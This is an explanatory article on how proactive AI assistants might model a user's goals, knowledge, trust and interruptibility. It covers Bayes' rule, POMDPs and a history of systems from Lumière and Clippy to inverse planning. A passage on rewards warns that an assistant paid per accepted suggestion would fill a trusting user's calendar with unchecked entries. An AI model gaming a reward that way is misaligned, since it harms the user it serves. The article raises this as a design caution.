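# Theory of mind in AI assistants: modelling one user's mental state, trust and preferred timing

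## What an assistant would have to know about its user

Most AI assistants wait for an instruction. A proactive assistant follows what its user is doing, in the mailbox or on the screen, and offers help unasked when it seems useful. Suppose such an assistant serves two colleagues, Ruth and Karim, who each receive an email in which a client suggests meeting on Thursday at three. The assistant could propose a calendar entry to both. Ruth accepts such proposals without opening the email to check the time. Karim turns down even correct ones if they arrive while he is busy. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (Nathani, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes both kinds of user and calls modelling them an open challenge.

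The email is the same in both cases, so the assistant has to look for the difference in the two people, as a good secretary would. The secretary would leave Karim alone until his deadline had passed, and would double-check anything meant for Ruth. This relies on what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and other mental states to someone and predict their behaviour from them. Premack and Woodruff, in *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?* (1978), called it a "theory" because nobody can observe such states directly, and because inferences about them yield predictions.

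A user model is whatever an assistant stores or computes about one user to adapt to that user. It need not describe the user's mind. A tally of Karim's refusals is a user model, and so is the hypothesis that he is finishing a budget and does not want to hear about Thursday until it is done. According to *Mind Modeling* (Gena, 2026), most user modelling has been closer to the tally, looking for correlations between what people do and what they seem to prefer.

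An intervention is any unrequested act of the assistant that reaches the user, such as a suggestion, a question or a finished piece of work. An alarm that Karim set falls outside the kind of intervention that Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) define in *Proactive Service Agents*. Although the program starts the exchange, Karim chose the time and content in advance, so the program had nothing to decide. Interventions differ in depth, which is how far the assistant goes on its own. Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, distinguish preparing, suggesting and executing. For the client's email, the assistant could draft the calendar entry and hold it back, show it to Karim for approval, or write it straight into the calendar.

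### Four hidden quantities

Whether the proposal is a good idea depends first on the user's goal. The client wants a meeting, but Karim may intend to decline or to send someone else.

Whether a user accepts a proposal also depends on what the user knows. In the simulated phones that Nathani and colleagues built, a notification shows the user only the sender, the subject and the first words of a new email, while the assistant receives the full text. The assistant can therefore propose a meeting that the user has not yet heard of. A sensible user would ignore the proposal and open the email first, but might have accepted the same proposal a minute later. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what a person knows from what a person values. The distinction matters here because a user who has not read the email needs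 time to read it, while one who has read it and does not want to go needs no proposal.

Trust is a user's confidence in an assistant and willingness to rely on it, whether or not the assistant deserves it. Ruth trusts her assistant a lot, so it can easily help or harm her. If it misreads the date and proposes Wednesday, she will accept.

Finally, the assistant would have to know the user's interruptibility, meaning whether they can take an interruption now. For Karim, this often determines whether the assistant should make a proposal now, however good the proposal is.

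A single refusal from Karim could reflect a problem with any of the four. He may not want the meeting, may not have seen the email, may doubt that the assistant got the time right, or may be busy. The right response differs in each case: drop the matter, wait until he has read the email, show him the sentence that contains the date, or come back in an hour. An assistant that records only "rejected" cannot choose between these responses. Tang and colleagues divide the hidden part of the situation differently, into the state of the task, the user's goals and preferences, the need and its urgency, attention and interruptibility, and the long-term outcome or quality of the relationship. They do not list the user's knowledge separately, though the half-read email suggests that it needs its own category.

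These quantities change at very different speeds. What Karim knows changes the moment he opens the email. His interruptibility can change almost as fast. *Souffleur* (2026), a paper on displays for voice assistants, cites research that found office workers switch activities every few minutes. His timing preference, meaning when and how often he is willing to be offered help, is more stable. He disliked interruptions last month and probably will next month. Goals lie in between, since winning this client may remain a goal for a year, while meeting on Thursday is a goal only until that day.

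A user's trust has both lasting and changing parts. Hoff and Bashir's review *Trust in automation* (2015) separates dispositional trust, which a person brings to machines in general, from situational trust, which depends on the circumstances, and learned trust, which comes from experience with a system. One person's trust can also differ between tasks. Oh and colleagues give the example of a developer who lets an assistant edit test code freely but reviews every change to the application code. If the developer starts reviewing the test edits too after a run of errors, their trust has probably fallen. A single lasting "trust score" per user would miss both the difference between tasks and the drop in trust.

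An assistant can observe some facts about its user directly and should not guess at them. If Ruth has said that the assistant may write to her calendar, that permission is one such fact. Oh and colleagues want such explicit delegation kept separate from inferred states like attention or confidence. Tang and colleagues go further and record permission in a separate ledger, which only a verified act of consent or withdrawal can change. Under that rule, Ruth's accepting fifty proposals without looking does not give the assistant permission to add the fifty-first without telling her.

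### Predicting a refusal and explaining it

Suppose an assistant has made Karim 100 proposals and he has rejected 60. The assistant could predict that he will reject 60% of future proposals, which will probably be fairly accurate if nothing changes. If it also explains the rejections by a mental state, such as Karim being busy, it can predict things that the percentage alone can't, especially what will happen if the assistant changes its behaviour.

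Suppose the 60 proposals Karim rejected all came in the morning and concerned internal meetings, while the 40 he accepted all came in the afternoon and concerned clients. He may be busy in the mornings, or he may not want calendar entries about internal meetings. The 100 cases can't show which is right, but the assistant can test the two explanations by holding internal proposals until the afternoon. Karim should accept them if mornings were the problem and keep refusing if he doesn't want such entries. The assistant couldn't predict his response to the new timing from the 60% rejection rate alone.

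Ho, Saxe and Cushman (2022), in *Planning with Theory of Mind*, distinguish predictive models, which give the expected value of one thing after someone observes another, from causal models, which give it after someone changes the other. In their example, Harold wants lunch from a Lebanese food truck, which he wrongly believes is in the north lot. He uses the south door only when the truck is in the south lot, so his use of that door predicts very well where he will go. But his friend Grace cannot get him to the truck by urging him through the south door, because he would still believe it was in the north lot and turn north once outside. She has to change his belief, for instance by telling him to look out of the south window. An assistant could make a similar mistake with Karim if he tends to accept proposals while his calendar is open because he opens it when he has time. It might open the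 calendar for him to get a proposal accepted, but this would not give him time.

Moore and colleagues distinguish associative theory of mind, a mapping from cues to behaviour, from causal theory of mind, an understanding of mental states as causes of behaviour. Associations are often enough. Ho and colleagues suggest that people rely on statistical regularities and habits in much of daily life, and that reasoning about mental causes takes more computation. An assistant that keeps making the same kind of offer in the same circumstances loses little by just counting how the user responded before. Causal understanding matters when the assistant considers a new hour, a new kind of task or a deeper intervention, because the old counts no longer apply.

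Explanations, unlike counts, can be wrong about the reason. Gena describes a robot that checks in with an elderly person about the day's medication. The person hesitates slightly and does not mention it. They may believe they have already taken it, may be unsure or have forgotten, or may be avoiding the subject. Gena proposes that the robot keep all three hypotheses, each with a degree of confidence, and ask a tactful question. Gena warns against over-interpretation, in which a system acts on beliefs or feelings that the user never expressed. The assistant therefore needs a way to hold several explanations at once and adjust its confidence in each as evidence comes in.

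### What a pause in typing is worth

Bayes' rule is the standard way to update the probability of a hypothesis after an observation. The size of the change depends on how much more often the observation occurs when the hypothesis is true than when it is false.

Karim has read the client's email and begun a reply. After a few words he stops typing for thirty seconds. He may be wondering whether Thursday is free, in which case a calendar proposal would be welcome, or he may be looking for a polite phrase. The following numbers are invented. At such moments Karim wants help 20% of the time. When he wants help, he pauses like this in 60% of cases; when he does not, in 15%. Then:

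$$P(\text{wants help} \mid \text{pause}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.2}{0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.15 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.12}{0.24} = 0.5$$

The same calculation works with whole numbers. Out of 100 such moments, Karim wants help in 20 and pauses in 12 of those. He also pauses in 12 of the 80 moments when he does not want help. He therefore wants help in 12 of the 24 moments when he pauses, so a pause raises the probability that he wants help from 20% to 50%.

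A colleague who writes slowly might stop to think in 45% of the moments when no help is wanted. For this person, the same pause raises the probability that help is wanted only to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.36), or 25%. The result differs because the figures that go into the rule describe a particular person. Other signals enter the rule in the same way. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry* (2025), a paper on programming assistants, treats rapid typing and frequent corrections as signs that a programmer is not open to interruption. If the inputs are bad, the rule produces a precise but useless probability, as it would if Karim's pauses meant that his phone had rung.

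### Acting on a belief that may be wrong

A belief state is the full set of probabilities the assistant currently assigns to the things about the user that it cannot observe. It might put 90% on Karim wanting the meeting, 95% on his having read the email and 70% on his being busy. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) explains why storing only the single best guess is not enough in general. The paper's example is a robot lost in an office building. If the robot acts only on its most likely location, it will never stop to read a sign, because it has no record of being unsure.

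The assistant also has to update its belief state as time passes, even if it observes nothing new. Suppose it is 90% sure at ten o'clock that Karim is busy. If a busy spell has a 40% chance of ending within half an hour, and a free person has a 10% chance of becoming busy, then by half past ten the probability that he is busy is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 55%. The assistant then uses Bayes' rule to update this figure with whatever it observes.

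A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, adds choice to this bookkeeping. It is a model of choosing actions over time when part of the situation is hidden. Its ingredients are:

- the possible situations, including their hidden parts;
- the available actions, which for Tang and colleagues are staying silent, asking, assisting and acting;
- the probability that each action leads from one situation to another;
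- the probability of each observation in each situation;
- a reward, which states how good each outcome is.

"Markov" means that the next situation depends only on the present one and the action taken, so the assistant can keep a belief state that summarises the past instead of storing the full history.

In the example of the reply to the client, after the pause, the assistant estimates a 50% chance that Karim wants help. A wanted proposal gains 2 points and an unwanted one loses 1, so proposing now is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 on average. Never proposing is worth 0, so an assistant that compared only these two options would propose now. But suppose Karim will open his calendar within five minutes if he wants help, and won't if he doesn't. The assistant can then wait and propose only if he opens it. Late help is worth a little less, say 1.5 points, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75.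 Waiting is better because the assistant can still propose later, with better information. Tang and colleagues include this option in the value of staying silent, so they hold that a good estimate of whether the user needs help is not enough to decide whether to offer it.

A question can provide the same information sooner, but it interrupts the user. It has no informational value if no possible answer would change what the assistant does next. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that a POMDP does not distinguish actions that change the world from actions that gather information, because in general every action does both. A proposal to Karim, for example, also tests whether he is busy. Ruth accepts wrong entries about as readily as right ones, so by Bayes' rule her "yes" to a proposed entry barely changes the probability that it is right.

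The reward therefore has to be chosen carefully. If the assistant earns a point whenever Ruth accepts a suggestion, it will score well while her calendar fills up with unchecked entries. Tang and colleagues therefore treat trust, engagement and acceptance as observations to interpret, and warn against maximising them automatically. They use the POMDP as a framework for analysis and don't assume that every existing system solves one. Parts of the scheme appear in concrete designs. *MindZero* (2026) keeps several hypotheses about the user's mental state, updates their probabilities at every step and uses those probabilities to weight its choice of help. *More Than Irrational* (2025) formulates the assistant's problem as a POMDP with a penalty for intervening, where the hidden state includes the user's own beliefs, which may be mistaken.

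### Stand-ins for Ruth and Karim

Testing how well an assistant models its user requires a user. A user simulator is a program, now usually a language model, that plays this role. It often follows a persona, a written description of a user's traits and preferences, such as "accepts calendar proposals without reading the email".

Researchers use simulated users for practical reasons. *SimulatorArena* (2025) notes that recruiting varied people for long conversations costs so much time and money that many studies can compare only a few models. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) adds that simulation is safer, because a half-trained assistant can make its mistakes on a program instead of a person. Recordings of real users are cheaper still, but they cannot react to the assistant. Nathani and colleagues argue that an assistant's behaviour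 shapes what its user does next, so a fair test needs a user who responds.

Simulation also helps with a problem in real use that Tang and colleagues observe: when the assistant stays silent, it never learns whether the user wanted help. With a simulated Karim, a researcher can run the same morning twice, once with the proposal at ten and once at half past ten, and compare the results. Because the researcher wrote the persona, they can also check the assistant's estimate of Karim's timing preference against the text, which no one can do with the real Karim. But a perfect score shows only that the assistant can recover the description. If the description leaves out why the real Karim refuses proposals, the assistant can match it exactly and still interrupt him at the wrong time.

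## From guessed goals to user types, 1993–2006

In 1993, researchers at Microsoft began work on Lumière, a help system for the spreadsheet program Excel. It would follow what a user was doing, guess the user's goal, and offer advice unasked when the user seemed stuck. It had little evidence to work from: mouse movements, keystrokes, the state of the spreadsheet and any question the user typed. Horvitz, Breese and colleagues describe the system in *The Lumière Project* (1998). Early in the project, the researchers tested whether human experts could do the same job.

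### Experts who believed their own guesses

The test was a Wizard of Oz study, in which people secretly do the work of the program that participants believe they are using. Participants of varying skill worked through a set of Excel tasks. The researchers told them that an experimental help system would track their activity and occasionally guess how to help. In fact, Excel experts in another room, out of earshot, watched each participant's screen and typed advice that appeared on a second monitor beside the participant. The experts did not know what the tasks were. Participants and experts both thought aloud while cameras recorded them.

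The experts managed to work out what participants wanted, but with difficulty. They were usually unsure of the goal and of whether advice would be worth giving, and sometimes understood only after a period of confusion. Poor advice caused problems because participants read it carefully and often took it seriously, although they knew the system was experimental. Even when the advice was irrelevant, they would start trying the features it described. The expert then mistook this for confirmation of the guess and sent more advice in the same direction.

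Bayes' rule shows where the experts went wrong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an expert thinks there is a 20% chance that a participant wants a chart. Before any advice, participants who want a chart open the chart menu 50% of the time, and the others 5% of the time, so opening the menu raises the probability from 20% to 71%. After the expert recommends charts, participants also open the menu out of curiosity. The rates rise to 80% and 60%, and opening the menu raises the probability only to 25%. An assistant that treats the two clicks alike will repeat the experts' mistake.

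With practice, the experts offered less advice, phrased it conditionally and broke it into small steps. Horvitz and colleagues give no counts for these patterns, so their study shows that the trap exists but not how often people fall into it.

### What Lumière read from mouse and keyboard

The sessions also gave the researchers a list of signs that a user might need help:

- search, such as looking through several menus or clicking on areas where nothing happens;
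- focus of attention, such as lingering on one object or passage after scrolling;
- introspection, meaning a sudden pause or a marked slowing after a period of activity;
- undesired effects, such as undoing an action or closing a dialog box just after opening it;
- inefficient commands, where a shortcut would have done the same job;
- the content and structure of the document, and how the user deals with them.

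The first versions of Lumière mostly left out document content, because interpreting it would have required detailed common-sense knowledge. To capture other signs of a user's goals, the Excel team built a special version of the program that reported menu visits, selections and other small events. Lumière combined these into patterns such as "no action for some seconds after scrolling". It could also speed up or slow down its clock to match how quickly a particular user gave commands, so that a thirty-second pause from a slow user would count for less than the same pause from a fast one.

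Lumière used a Bayesian network to infer needs from signs. In this kind of diagram, arrows run from each variable to the variables it influences, and a table gives the probability of each variable's values for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. In a small example from the paper, the user's expertise and the difficulty of the task influence whether the user needs help. Needing help makes both a pause and a recent search through menus more likely. Distraction also makes a pause more likely, because people stop when something unrelated catches their attention. A pause could therefore come from either distraction or a need for help, but a search through menus before the pause makes a need for help more likely.

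Experts supplied the structure and probabilities. The Excel model covered about 40 problems a user might have. A separate component recognised about 600 terms in typed questions, and Lumière combined its results with the evidence from the user's actions.

Evidence also becomes less informative with age, so a pause ten minutes ago reveals little about what the user needs now. The researchers considered tracking how goals change from one moment to the next, but they also developed a simpler method that infers only the present goal and gradually discounts old observations. For each sign, experts chose a horizon, during which it keeps its full weight, and a rate at which it fades afterwards, sometimes expressed as a half-life counted in user actions. As the sign fades, its probabilities move from the values for "this has just happened" to the values for "this did not happen".

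The invented figures for Karim's pause show the effect. The pause raised the probability that he wants help from 20% to 50%, because he pauses in 60% of the moments when he wants help and in 15% of the others. He therefore does not pause in 40% and 85% of them, respectively. With a half-life of ten actions and no horizon, after ten actions the 60% has fallen halfway to 40% and the 15% has risen halfway to 85%, so both are 50%. The pause is no longer evidence either way, and the probability is back at 20%. After thirty actions it is 12%, close to the 11% that would result if he had not paused.

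Lumière kept a lasting profile of each user's competence, based on the tasks they had completed and the help topics they had read. It also computed the probability that the user would welcome help at that moment. When this probability exceeded a threshold, Lumière showed advice in a small window. The window did not interrupt typing, and if the user ignored it, it disappeared with a short apology. The same advice did not return until the most likely topics had changed.

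Users set the threshold themselves with a slider in the window that ran from "bother me less" to "bother me more", as Horvitz explains on the project's web page, *Lumiere Project*. Lumière inferred what users needed but let them state how much interruption was acceptable.

### What reached Office 97

In January 1997, Microsoft shipped the Office Assistant, an animated character best known as the paperclip Clippy. It descended from Lumière and kept its Bayesian inference about users' goals, but widened its range and added information about the current view and document. It also dropped most of what concerned the individual user, as Horvitz and colleagues describe in their paper.

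| | Lumière for Excel | Office Assistant, 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Needs covered | about 40 problems | up to thousands of goals in each application |
| User's competence | lasting profile | not modelled |
| User's actions | patterns over time | a few recent, simple actions |
| Typed questions | combined with evidence from actions | interpreted without recent actions or context |
| Probability that help is welcome | decides when to offer it | not used |

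The Bayesian part of the product responded only when the user asked for help. The Office team added a simple system of rules to bring the character forward with tips. Horvitz writes that the researchers worried as soon as they heard of this plan, because they expected it to distract people. Salon (1997), in an article that drew on an interview with Horvitz, described the periodic tips as essentially random. In April 2001, Microsoft announced that the next version, Office XP, would have the Assistant turned off by default, saying that the software had become so easy to use that nobody needed the Assistant.

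Clippy is still the standard example of unwanted help. *Intelligent Failures*, a later study of 1,148 Clippy memes, found that the jokes play on a character who is clever in one way but lacks interpersonal intelligence. Clippy is a poor example of what goes wrong when an assistant infers whether its user wants to be interrupted, because it made no such inference. It is unclear whether Lumière would have done better, because Horvitz and colleagues describe how its unrequested help worked but report no comparison of people who worked with and without it.

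### The price of a wrong offer

A later Microsoft system, LookOut, handled almost the same situation as that of Ruth, Karim and the client's email. When a user opened a message in the mail program Outlook, LookOut used a text classifier to estimate the probability that the user would want to see the calendar or schedule an appointment. The classifier was initially trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. If LookOut went ahead, it looked for a date and time, opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to correct and save. If it could not find an exact time, it showed the likely day, week or month instead of guessing.

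Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), derives when LookOut should act from the value of four outcomes. Call the action *A* and the user's goal *G*, here the wish to schedule something. The system can act or not act, and in each case the user may or may not have the goal. Write *u* for the value of an outcome to the user and *p* for the probability of the goal, given what the system has observed. Acting is better on average than doing nothing if

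$$p\,u(A,G)+(1-p)\,u(A,\neg G) > p\,u(\neg A,G)+(1-p)\,u(\neg A,\neg G).$$

Two differences contain everything that matters here. The gain from acting when the user wants help is *B* = *u*(*A*,*G*) − *u*(¬*A*,*G*). The loss from acting when the user does not want it is *L* = *u*(¬*A*,¬*G*) − *u*(*A*,¬*G*). Moving the terms with *p* to one side and those with 1 − *p* to the other gives

$$pB > (1-p)L, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p > \frac{L}{L+B}.$$

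Suppose a wanted calendar entry is worth 0.6 to both Ruth and Karim. An unwanted one is worth −0.4 to Ruth, who closes the window and carries on, but −0.9 to Karim, who loses his train of thought. Ruth's threshold is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6) = 0.4, and Karim's is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6. If the classifier estimates a 0.5 probability that each wants an entry, the assistant should open the calendar for Ruth but not for Karim, because a mistake is worse for him.

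The threshold depends only on the ratio of *B* to *L*, so it can be set from the number of useless offers a user would tolerate for one useful one, without measuring annoyance on an absolute scale. A user who would tolerate three has a threshold of 1/4.

The threshold also depends on circumstances. Horvitz points out that deep concentration on another task makes an unwanted offer worse, which raises *L* and the threshold. A larger screen lowers *L*, because a new window covers less of the user's work. Being in a hurry can make a lack of wanted help worse, which raises *B* and lowers the threshold. Before a deadline, Karim may be both absorbed and rushed. If *B* rises from 0.6 to 0.9 while *L* stays at 0.9, his threshold falls from 0.6 to 0.5. The assistant therefore cannot decide whether to hold back just from knowing that he is busy.

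LookOut could also ask. An unwanted question is usually less harmful than an unwanted action, but asking helps less than doing what the user wanted. Suppose that for both colleagues, asking is worth 0.4 more than doing nothing if they have the goal and 0.3 less if they don't. The assistant should then do nothing if the probability that Karim has the goal is below 0.43, act if it is above 0.75, and ask if it is in between, for example at 0.5. For Ruth, asking is never the best choice, because an unwanted action is hardly worse for her than an unwanted question. Mutlu, who teaches interaction design at the University of Wisconsin, was still presenting this choice to students in 2026, as "act, ask, or wait".

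The rule works well only if its values are accurate. LookOut came with default values, and users could change these or set the two thresholds directly. It did not infer from Ruth's behaviour how much a mistake would harm her. Her figure of 0.4 covers only the annoyance of an unwanted window. If LookOut misread the date, Ruth would have to notice before saving, and she does not check. A value for *L* that included a missed meeting would be much higher, but her reactions at the time would not reveal this.

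### How long to wait

The second half of Horvitz's paper moves from whether to offer help to when to offer it. An offer is distracting if it comes before the user has finished reading, and less useful if it comes too late. To find a good delay, Horvitz recorded how long several users spent on a message before they called up the scheduling functions themselves. They took a matter of seconds, and the time increased with the length of the message along an S-shaped curve, so beyond a certain length, extra text added little time.

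LookOut used a standard curve from these studies, but it could also learn a personal one. It stored the length of each message and the time before the user started scheduling, then fitted a line of straight segments to these pairs. Users could instead set a fixed delay. After asking a question, LookOut based how long it waited for an answer on its estimate of the goal's probability, and it waited longer if its microphone picked up a "hmmm".

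This is an early model of one person's timing, learned from that person's behaviour. But it covers only how long the user takes to read and decide, which is one part of a timing preference. Karim may finish an email in six seconds and still not want to hear about Thursday until the afternoon. The data also come only from messages after which the user chose to schedule something, so they include no moments when Karim would have found any offer a nuisance.

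### Sensors in the office

To find such moments, Fogarty, Hudson and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University looked at what was going on around the user. For *Predicting Human Interruptibility with Sensors* (2005), they recorded 602 hours of sound and video in the offices of four university administrators. About twice an hour, they used a loudspeaker to prompt the administrators to rate how interruptible they were, from 1 to 5. In 32% of 672 cases the rating was 5, "highly non-interruptible". This includes 54 cases in which the administrator did not answer, usually because of a phone call or a visitor.

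A program that never predicted a 5 would be right 68.0% of the time. Forty people who did not know the administrators watched clips of 15 or 30 seconds and distinguished the fives from the rest with 76.9% accuracy. The best statistical model reached 82.4%. Predictions based only on whether anyone in the office was talking were 75.9% accurate. On the full five-point scale, the observers were right 30.7% of the time and the best model 51.5%.

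The observers tended to overestimate how interruptible the administrators were. About half of all their estimates were higher than the administrators' own ratings, and only 19% were lower. Fogarty and colleagues suggest that people who want to interrupt may tend to see others as available. Observers who felt confident were no more accurate than the others.

In that study, people had watched the recordings and noted by hand what a sensor would have detected. For *Examining the Robustness of Sensor-Based Statistical Models of Human Interruptibility* (2004), Fogarty, Hudson and Lai installed real sensors in the offices of ten employees of a corporate research laboratory. The sensors registered sound, movement, the door, the telephone and computer activity. The general model was right in 79.5% of 975 cases, against 70.1% for never predicting a 5, the rating for highly non-interruptible moments.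 But it identified only 135 of the 292 moments that employees gave that rating, so an assistant that relied on it would have treated more than half of the worst moments as acceptable.

Separate models for each occupation were more accurate, at 87.7% for managers, 81.1% for researchers and 80.1% for interns, partly because the same sign means different things in different jobs. For the managers, the best sign of a bad moment was a telephone off the hook. For the researchers, it was talking, followed by mouse activity in a programming tool. The interns shared offices, where brief talk could easily come from someone else, so their model used long stretches of talk instead.

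People in the same job differed widely as well. One researcher answered "highly interruptible" 67 times out of 105, and another only 4 times out of 104. A model of the average researcher would suit neither. Data from other people can still help before an assistant has enough data on its own user. When Fogarty and colleagues added the managers' data to the researchers' model at a low weight, its early predictions improved, but the advantage disappeared as the researchers' own data accumulated.

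Asking users for personal data can annoy them, though. One intern disliked the requests for ratings so much that she asked for the sensors to be removed. *BusyBody* (2004), developed at Microsoft by Horvitz, Koch and Apacible, occasionally asked users how interruptible they were, but only during a training phase. It then used computer activity, meetings, location and other circumstances to predict how disruptive an interruption would be for that particular person. This prediction is a personal estimate of *L* in LookOut's rule, and it changes through the day. *BusyBody* did not estimate *B*, the value of the help, which also differs between users.

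### Frustrated now, or easily frustrated

In *Who's Asking For Help?* (2006), Bowen Hui and Craig Boutilier, computer scientists at the University of Toronto, tried to infer personal differences between users. They built an assistant for a text editor that could suggest completions for a half-typed word. As the user typed, the assistant had to decide whether to show suggestions.

The model treats frustration and neediness as states that change during a session, each with three levels. Distractibility and independence, the tendency to work without help, are fixed traits, also with three levels each. Two more fixed traits, with two levels each, describe how easily the user becomes frustrated or needy. A user's type is the combination of all four traits, which gives 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 types.

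The assistant has to infer the user's frustration, neediness, distraction and independence from behaviour. It takes hammering on the keyboard, rapid clicks and quick back-and-forth mouse movements as signs of frustration. Erasing many characters suggests neediness. Pausing and wandering through menus can come from neediness or distraction. What accepting a suggestion shows about independence depends on how good the suggestion was, because someone who accepts poor ones probably likes having help.

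A dynamic Bayesian network links these over time by repeating the same network at every step and adding arrows from one step to the next. The user's current frustration depends on their frustration a moment ago and on how easily they become frustrated, while the traits carry over. With each observation, the assistant updates its beliefs about the user's current state and type. One burst of angry clicking mainly indicates that the user is frustrated now. If it keeps happening, the user is probably easily frustrated.

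A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly an assistant can infer a user's type. Suppose easily frustrated people become frustrated on 40% of comparable occasions and others on 10%, and the two types are equally common. One episode raises the probability that Karim is easily frustrated from 50% to 80%. If he is frustrated on three occasions out of five, the probability is 97%. The real task is harder because the assistant also has to infer whether he was frustrated on each occasion.

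To choose an action, the assistant weighs the benefit of a suggestion the user accepts against the downside of one the user doesn't accept. Both depend on the user's state and traits, so the assistant averages them over its belief state. In effect, it estimates *B* and *L* from the user's behaviour instead of having the user enter them. However, the formulas that turn a given state into a benefit or downside are the same for everyone, and Hui and Boutilier wrote them by hand.

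They first tested the assistant on simulated users, with 100 runs for each type and texts of about 200 words. On average, its belief settled on the correct type in all 36 cases, after 20 to 150 words. The simulated users came from the same network that the assistant used to interpret them, so the test could not show whether real people fall into these types.

The simulations also compared the adaptive assistant with simpler rules. One rule showed suggestions whenever their estimated quality was high enough. The adaptive assistant earned more reward than this rule for 17 user types, about the same for 12 and slightly less for 7. Always making suggestions worked best for needy, dependent users who were neither easily distracted nor easily frustrated, with an average reward of 1.64 per step against 0.93 for the adaptive assistant. For independent users who needed little help, always making suggestions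 scored about −10 and the adaptive assistant around −2, while an assistant that never made suggestions would have scored 0. The adaptive assistant scored below 0 because it still showed these users some suggestions that it predicted would be worthwhile, which lowered its reward overall.

### Forty-five typists and four testers

Hui and Boutilier collected data from 45 people to replace their hand-written probabilities. Most people type too well to need word completion, so the participants used a Dvorak keyboard, which has an unfamiliar layout. Each worked under three conditions designed to provoke different states: delays and sticking keys, distracting pop-ups with sound, and a text full of long and obscure words. At the end of each clause, the program prompted them to report how frustrated and how needy they were. Afterwards, they filled in a questionnaire about their general tendencies.

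The results only partly supported the idea of different user types. A statistical analysis matched 10 of the 19 questionnaire items to the trait they were meant to measure, matched 2 to another trait and left 7 undetermined. Many of the 36 types did not occur, possibly because the sample was small. Participants rarely expressed frustration physically, and when they did, it was usually by a pause or a sigh. An assistant that relied on signs such as hammering on the keyboard would miss most of it, although Hui and Boutilier suspect that people behaved more calmly because a researcher was in the room.

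They then tested the assistant on four people, using probabilities learned mainly from these data. Each person copied ten sentences on a Dvorak keyboard under each of four rules: always suggest, never suggest, suggest above a fixed quality, and adapt to the user. Three liked constant suggestions best, the two selective rules next, and no suggestions least. The fourth preferred either constant suggestions or none, because he could not predict when the selective rules would make a suggestion.

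Four people are too few to show whether adaptation works, and the test conditions were unfavourable to it. All four typed only 4 to 8 words a minute, so all of them wanted help. The software also ran slowly in the adaptive version, and two participants said they would have ranked it above the fixed-quality rule without the delay. But users' reports were a poor measure of how much the suggestions helped. The participants felt that more suggestions saved them time, yet they were fastest with none and slowest with constant suggestions. Acceptance rates were no more reliable, since all four thought the adaptive version made better suggestions but accepted a larger share under the fixed-quality rule.

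The assistant correctly inferred that all four were dependent and needy. It still did not give them the constant help they wanted, because its fixed formulas for benefits and drawbacks assumed that users of the same type value a suggestion equally. Hui and Boutilier propose learning these values for each user as well, and treating a wish for predictable software as another preference to infer. They also want to replace their rule, which considers only the next step, with a POMDP. The assistant could then offer a suggestion partly to learn from the user's response, and allow for the chance that a user who has seen too many bad suggestions will stop looking at them.

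## Inferring beliefs and desires from actions, 2009–2018

Hui and Boutilier's typing assistant and Lumière both relied on probabilities from experts or collected data, and each new kind of situation needed new ones. Cognitive scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology instead calculated such probabilities by assuming that people choose roughly the best way to get what they want. A program that makes this assumption can work out how likely someone with a certain goal is to take a certain action, even in a situation that nobody has recorded.

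### Planning in reverse

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, start from a woman who is walking down the street, stops, turns and runs the other way. She may be moving erratically towards her goal, she may have changed her mind, or she may have finished an errand such as posting a letter. Planning leads from a goal to actions. Inverse planning uses Bayes' rule to work back from the actions to the goal:

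$$P(\text{Goal}\mid\text{Actions},\text{Environment}) \propto P(\text{Actions}\mid\text{Goal},\text{Environment})\;P(\text{Goal}\mid\text{Environment})$$

∝ means "proportional to". The observer calculates the right-hand side for every possible goal, then scales the results so that they add up to 1. The first factor on the right comes from a planner, a procedure that finds the way to reach a goal with the least effort. In the paper's mazes, a straight step counts as 1 unit of effort and a diagonal step as √2. The last factor is the probability of the goal before anyone has moved.

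People don't always take the best route, so the model gives better routes a higher probability instead of assuming the person will take the best one. The probability of an action is proportional to *e* raised to the power of β times its value, where the value is the negative of the expected cost. The parameter β sets how consistently the person picks the best option, from choosing at random when β = 0 to almost never erring when β is very high.

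Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone is equally likely to be heading for A or B and comes to a wall with a gap in it. The route to A is equally long around the wall and through the gap. The route to B has length 10 through the gap and 12 around the wall. With β = 1, a person heading for B goes around with probability *e*⁻¹² / (*e*⁻¹² + *e*⁻¹⁰), or 12%, and a person heading for A does so 50% of the time. Seeing the person go around therefore raises the probability of A from 50% to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.12), or 81%. With β = 0.25, it rises only to 57%, so an observer who misjudges how careful the person is will draw the wrong conclusion from the detour.

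Baker and colleagues tested the model on 16 people, who watched 99 short animations of a dot moving through such mazes and rated how likely each of three goals was. The best version of the model, which allowed the goal to change occasionally, made predictions that had a correlation of 0.97 with the average ratings (1 would be a perfect fit). A version with one fixed goal reached 0.82, because it could explain a change of direction only as an error. Allowing the goal to change also makes older actions count for less, as in Lumière, but here the rate at which they lose weight follows from how often goals change.

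A much simpler rule, that the goal is whatever the dot last moved towards, reached 0.96. It failed mainly where the latest steps fitted two goals equally well. If the dot had gone around a wall with a gap in it, people rated one goal, A, nearly twice as likely as the other, B, because someone heading for B would have used the gap. The simple rule didn't use the detour, so it gave the two goals about equal ratings. Inverse planning therefore adds little in easy cases but helps when an option that someone passed up reveals the goal.

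### The student and the food trucks

The dot in these mazes represented an agent that knew where everything was. Karim often knows less, for example when he has seen only the first words of the client's email. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to people whose beliefs may be incomplete or false.

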